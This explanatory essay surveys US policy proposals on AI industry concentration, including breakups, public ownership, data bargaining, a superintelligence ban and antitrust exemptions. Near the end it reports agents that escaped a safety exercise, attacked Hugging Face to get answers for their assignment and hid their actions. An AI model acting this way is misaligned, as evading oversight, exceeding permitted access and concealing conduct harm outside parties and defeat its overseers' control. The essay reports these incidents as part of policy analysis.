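Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Seattle, wants to stop companies that own AI infrastructure from also owning AI systems. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, when asked on 1 December, she said Amazon's cloud business would have to give up one or the other, although Amazon has its headquarters in her district. Her framework would also require safety testing and federal charters. Companies now incorporate under state law, which let Standard Oil escape Ohio's judgment by reorganizing in New Jersey.

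Her model is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial banking from investment banking. It split even the Morgan bank, and some of the bank's partners left to found Morgan Stanley. Congress repealed the central parts of the separation in 1999, after decades of pressure from banks.

A split of this kind would remove a conflict of interest. A cloud company with no model of its own has no reason to keep chips from a laboratory that might beat it. But the split wouldn't make any single market less concentrated. If Google sold its cloud business, the buyer would still have 16% of cloud sales, and there would still be five frontier laboratories. To lower the HHI, the government would have to divide a company within one market. Splitting a firm into parts with shares a and b reduces the index by 2ab, so dividing Amazon's 26% of the cloud market into equal halves would lower it by

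2 × 13 × 13 = 338 points,

from roughly 1,355 to 1,017.

Opponents of a separation law can argue that Google's chips, data centers and models are good partly because one company designs them together, and that its chips are among the best hopes for competition with Nvidia. This is a serious objection, but the FTC's staff found that cloud companies and separately owned laboratories had also planned to design chips together, which suggests that contracts can provide some of the benefits of common ownership. The law would also have to define ownership carefully. If minority stakes didn't count, Amazon could sell off its own models and keep its investment in Anthropic.

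A milder approach lets a company own both businesses but forbids it to favor itself. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests requiring cloud companies to serve everyone on equal terms, as the law has long required of railroads and telephone companies. A bill by the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar takes a similar approach to online platforms. Earlier versions would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products. The senators reintroduced the bill in June, and the industry opposed it again, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

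Rules against self-preference are harder to enforce than a breakup, because a regulator has to determine whether an AI lab waited months for chips because of a shortage or because its cloud provider favored its own business. The AI Now Institute's *Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack* argues for acting on every layer together, since a company can use its control of one layer to gain control of another.

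### Public ownership

Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill he introduced on 18 June 2026, would tax the largest AI companies once, by taking half of their stock and putting the shares in a public fund. A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them first, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. This would split Google differently from Jayapal's plan, separating Gemini from advertising, and might be harder to do because Google now includes AI answers in its search results.

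In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public should share in the companies' profits through the fund, as Alaskans do in their state's oil revenue, because the public made the books, articles, code and conversations on which the companies trained their models. The fund would also hold half of the votes, enough to block decisions but not to impose them. A commission of seven would cast those votes. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

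Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to start by paying out 5% a year. Shared among about 340 million people, that comes to

0.05 × $7 trillion ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,030 each.

But young technology companies seldom pay dividends, and several AI firms are spending more than they earn. If the fund had to sell 5% of its shares every year to pay for the checks, its stake would shrink from 50% to about 30% in ten years (50 × 0.95¹⁰), and it would lose the power to block decisions long before that. Paying for the checks and keeping that power therefore conflict unless the companies become very profitable.

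The best criticism comes from people who share Bernie Sanders's aims. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) point out that a government with trillions of dollars in AI stock would want the stock to rise. It might then regulate less strictly, tolerate mistreatment of workers or protect the companies from competition. They argue that Norway's wealth fund, with its large oil holdings, hasn't made oil companies greener and has made the government slower to act on the climate. The conservative writer Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, likewise warns that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail, which is close to Warren's fear of a bailout.

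Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of such stakes overlook their "civic dividends". An owner can also demand information and vote on a decision before the company makes it, while a regulator often learns of it afterward. This defense works best if the commission is independent of both the companies and the president, because a president who could dismiss its members would gain a say over every major AI company.

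Analysts interviewed by The Center Square expect the tax to push companies abroad. A company could move its headquarters more easily than its data centers, which take years to build, but it could build new data centers elsewhere.

### A public alternative

Sanders and Schneier would tax data centers' energy use to share the wealth, and have governments build their own AI models. This "public option" would give customers an alternative to private companies without replacing those companies. Switzerland has an early example in Apertus, which public researchers trained on properly licensed data using existing public supercomputers. Apertus is far more open than the leading commercial models and complies better with European rules, but it is much less capable.

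The government might be able to afford a better one. At about $30,000 each, 100,000 high-end chips would cost $3 billion, before buildings and electricity. That is about 1.4% of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. By the earlier estimate, that many chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. The experiments before that run would cost more. The government would also have to buy most of the chips from Nvidia and replace them within several years.

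Even if a public model weren't the best, schools and county offices could use it for summaries and translations, which would limit what companies could charge for such work. It would not compete with company models on the most demanding tasks. Public data centers open to universities and start-ups might do more at the frontier, by letting outsiders test ideas that only the big laboratories can afford to test now.

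With a government chatbot, millions of people would tell the state what they now tell OpenAI. One way to avoid this is to publish the model and let libraries, universities or cooperatives run it. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* also proposes user-owned cooperatives as a way to run AI businesses.

### Bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to bargain collectively over their data, as unions do over wages. A single newspaper that refuses to license its archive gives up a fee, and the next model is hardly any worse. If most newspapers handed their rights to one organization, its refusal would cut off much of the AI labs' supply of new reporting. The organization could negotiate payment, limit how companies use the material, or require them to report on that use. Users could bargain over their chatbot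 conversations in the same way.

This would weaken the companies' control of information and move some of their profits to the people who supply it. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, because newspapers that jointly set a price look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask competition agencies for a "safe harbor", a written assurance that such groups are legal. Even reformers may disagree about this request, because Baker lists support for collective action by small suppliers as one of the positions that separate antimonopolists from the other camps.

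Bargaining could also backfire by favoring established AI companies. Google can pay a license fee that would ruin a new laboratory, and companies that have already copied the archives have less need to pay than later entrants. Lower fees for small developers would help with the first problem. The advantage of having already copied the archives is harder to address, although old archives lose value as the world changes, and chatbots need new reporting to answer questions about current news.

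The paper questions whether regulation alone would be enough, partly because AI laboratories have so much political influence. They could use the same influence to oppose a safe harbor, but producers could begin organizing and blocking unauthorized copying without waiting for Congress.

### Limits on political money

In May 2026 Sanders and Summer Lee, a Democratic representative from Pennsylvania, introduced legislation to abolish super PACs, according to *Bernie Sanders proposes bill to give the public a 50% stake* (2026). Casar also wants to abolish them. A contribution limit would have much the same effect. Under a $5,000 limit, for example, Marc Andreessen's $25 million gift to Leading the Future would have been 5,000 times the maximum.

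A federal appeals court struck down limits on donations to super PACs in *SpeechNow*, so a new limit would probably need a contrary Supreme Court ruling or a constitutional amendment to stand. Maine's voters approved a $5,000 limit in 2024, and a federal judge blocked it the following year. Congress could, with less legal risk, require nonprofits that give to super PACs to name their own donors, which would have shown who paid for much of Public First's advertising.

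Even a successful ban would let billionaires buy advertisements themselves. It would mainly affect donors who need others to pool money and run a campaign for them. It wouldn't limit lobbying or remove the stakes and contracts that give officials their own reasons to help the companies. The side backed by AI money lost most of the close races in 2026, so the ban would help mostly by removing the threat that Casar thinks keeps candidates quiet.

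### The ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go further and ban the technology that might give one company a decisive lead. They announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it later that month. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control. If it worked, it would prevent the first step from concentration to catastrophe by keeping any company from getting far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

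*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A new department would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means they would have to dissolve.

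The words "match or exceed" could cover a great deal. Models already write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions as well as most people can, and Reason's article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that current systems would fall under the bill. A court could read "a broad range" narrowly, but engineers facing prison might not want to rely on that. The second part of the definition is closer to what worries people, but it is harder to test because a laboratory can't safely let its model try to overthrow a government.

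The other main objection is that China would continue. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to slow other countries down. Export controls are more effective while the best chips depend on American designs, but an agreement would need inspections that no country has yet accepted.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill faces long odds in the Republican Congress. Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would target the feedback loop directly, though someone would have to decide how much of an AI researcher's work AI may do.

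The effect of a pause on the leading AI companies would depend on what it stopped. If it stopped all training, they would keep their lead without having to spend money defending it. If it only stopped companies from exceeding a certain level, a laboratory six months behind would reach that level about six months after the leaders, who would then lose much of their advantage.

### Rules inside the companies

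Some checks need no new law. One is a board that can dismiss the chief executive, although the founders of several AI firms have arranged not to depend on outside shareholders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends that developers adopt rules against helping anyone seize power, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving one small group sole access to the best systems.

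In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. A model that refuses could preserve the check that soldiers and officials have provided in past coups by refusing to cooperate.

The rule's obvious weakness is that Anthropic wrote it and can rewrite it, and xAI's changes to Grok show how quickly a company can alter a model's behavior. The constitution applies to Anthropic's main models but not to every specialized one, and training also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow its rules. Still, publishing the rule makes a secret change riskier, since employees and outside testers can compare what Anthropic promised with what the model does. The check would be stronger if an auditor Anthropic couldn't dismiss had access to the model versions the company uses internally.

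### Whether regulation protects the largest firms

Free-market critics argue that AI regulation would help the companies it is supposed to restrain. The conservative writer Bolt (2026), in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, warns that regulation could entrench the largest companies. For example, a $5 million annual audit would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million a year, but only about 0.01% of the $45 billion a year that Anthropic was reportedly earning in May.

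Anthropic's Dario Amodei strengthened this suspicion in September when he called for a deliberate slowdown and an antitrust exemption that would let rivals agree to it. Without an exemption, competitors who jointly delay their products risk prosecution as a cartel. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking "barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

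Opposition to an antitrust exemption for AI companies came from both left and right. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, relays a Politico report in which Hawley says he will never let three or four of the world's most powerful companies "collude together". Ted Cruz, who usually disagrees with Hawley about AI, called the idea "lunacy". On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The companies do have some support in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that a group of senators had tried to put an exemption into the annual defense bill.

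If five laboratories agreed to postpone their next models, they would avoid a dangerous race, but each would also save billions of dollars while it kept selling its current models. Amodei's sincerity is therefore not enough reason to allow such an agreement. It would be safer for a public body to set the terms, publish them and leave smaller laboratories free to catch up. Newspapers that want to bargain together are also asking for an exemption from antitrust law, but they would use it against much larger companies.

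Size thresholds address the complaint about costs fairly well. The FRONTIER Act would put heavier duties on larger companies, and California's law on frontier models imposes its fullest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, a $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue, which is unlikely to stop a serious competitor. Revenue is also a more durable test than compute. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer, according to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer.

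Thresholds work less well when companies need permission to release a model. A six-month wait for approval might bankrupt a laboratory with one product, while Google could rely on its advertising revenue. Large companies also have more staff to argue with officials and can hire more former officials. The objection that regulation entrenches large companies is therefore much stronger against licensing than against audits or published safety reports.

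AI regulation doesn't explain today's concentration, since Nvidia, Amazon and Google reached their positions with almost none. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that some rules, such as requiring products from different companies to work together, make it easier for newcomers to compete. Regulation can increase concentration by burdening every company or reduce it by opening a dominant company's systems to rivals.

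### Spreading powerful AI or guarding it

Breaking up companies, publishing models and building public data centers would all put powerful AI in more hands. That makes it harder for anyone to dominate, but easier for someone to do serious harm. Suppose each organization with a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance per year of using it, or letting someone steal it, for a mass attack. With five such organizations, the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.5%. With 1,000, it is

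1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The numbers are invented, and real organizations would not be independent or equally reliable. But if one attack is enough to cause a disaster, a small risk from each holder adds up quickly.

Guarding models closely also has a drawback, because it gives the developer power over who gets access. In *Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, from Chicago's Morning Answer, Jessica Melugin of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute praises Anthropic for redirecting questions about bioweapons to a weaker model, and for giving about 200 organizations early access so that they could fix their software. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. But Anthropic also chose the 200 organizations, so it decided who could defend themselves first.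 Melugin's argument relies on the company to use that power well.

Close guarding doesn't prevent accidents, either, even inside one of the world's best-funded laboratories. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise, attacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

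The experts in the Delphi study rated weapons and cyberattacks almost exactly as severe as power centralization, so their ratings don't favor either side. The balance between these risks probably depends on the model. A model that can sort email poses little danger in anyone's hands, and keeping it secret would only protect its owner's profits. Delaying the release of a model that can find flaws in most of the world's software gives defenders time to repair them. The best open-weight models already trail the leading models by some months, which provides a short, unplanned delay.

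Publishing models also spreads power over information more than it spreads economic power. Vincent and colleagues observe that people need capital to profit from open models. But outsiders can examine an open-weight model for political slant and keep a copy that its developer can't change.

The trade-off is less severe if many people share control of a model without each having a copy. Banks require two employees to open a vault, which divides authority without distributing the money. A frontier laboratory could be required to get approval from its board, an outside auditor and a public agency before using its best model for certain purposes. This would protect against a rogue executive, but not if all three answered to the same president.

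### Where left and right divide

The main positions on these remedies cut across the parties more than the usual arguments about business do:

| Remedy | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight | Sanders and Casar want a new department to approve advanced AI | Hawley wants mandatory testing; Ferguson distrusts rules that the companies request |
| Breakups | Jayapal would separate infrastructure from AI systems | Hawley has called for breaking up Meta |
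| Public ownership | Sanders wants half the stock; Sanders and Schneier prefer public models | Trump wants a stake of unstated size; Kimball opposes the idea |
| Redistribution | Sanders wants direct payments and public services; Warren wants an AI tax | Hawley puts work before payments; Vance prefers "pre-distribution" |
| A halt | Sanders and Casar want a ban and a pause | Hawley wants a moratorium on data centers; Trump opposes slowing down |

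Differing trust in federal agencies explains much of this disagreement. Melugin groups Hawley with Warren and Sanders as politicians who like big government when they run it. She thinks officials can't foresee how the technology will develop, and that people who fear Musk's control of AI should fear the Chinese Communist Party's more. Hawley shares her distrust of experts but not her confidence in companies. Sanders and Casar expect a new department to restrain the industry, although any department created before January 2029 would probably start under a secretary chosen by Trump.

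Remedies also differ in how much continuing trust in government they require. After a breakup, a court or agency has to enforce the separation, but it doesn't have to judge every new model. A limit on donations requires even less discretion. A licensing department or a government shareholder would make important decisions about AI companies every year. A conservative who fears both Google and Washington could therefore support Jayapal's separation more easily than Sanders's fund. Hawley's position on Meta suggests that such support exists, though most Republicans have not gone that far.

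Public ownership has gained support on the right for different reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Trump had proposed taking government stakes in AI companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares for Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic had suggested public funds with a stake in AI's growth. Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires expect friendly policies to make up for whatever they give up. A small stake without voting rights would not change who controls the companies.

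Redistribution has the same problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vance says Trump wants Americans to have a stake in AI companies but prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. The term generally means giving people assets or bargaining power before the market distributes income, rather than taxing that income and redistributing it afterward. That fits Hawley's admiration for the Homestead Act better than a monthly check does. But giving a child $1,000 of Nvidia stock or an adult a $1,000 dividend doesn't give either of them more say over Nvidia.

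In the debate over halting development, the two sides agree most about data centers. Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, Bannon has joined the fight against the centers, and by November Hawley also wanted a national moratorium. But a company that met Hawley's conditions on power and water could still train a superintelligence in its new data center, while Sanders would send the company's executives to prison for training one.
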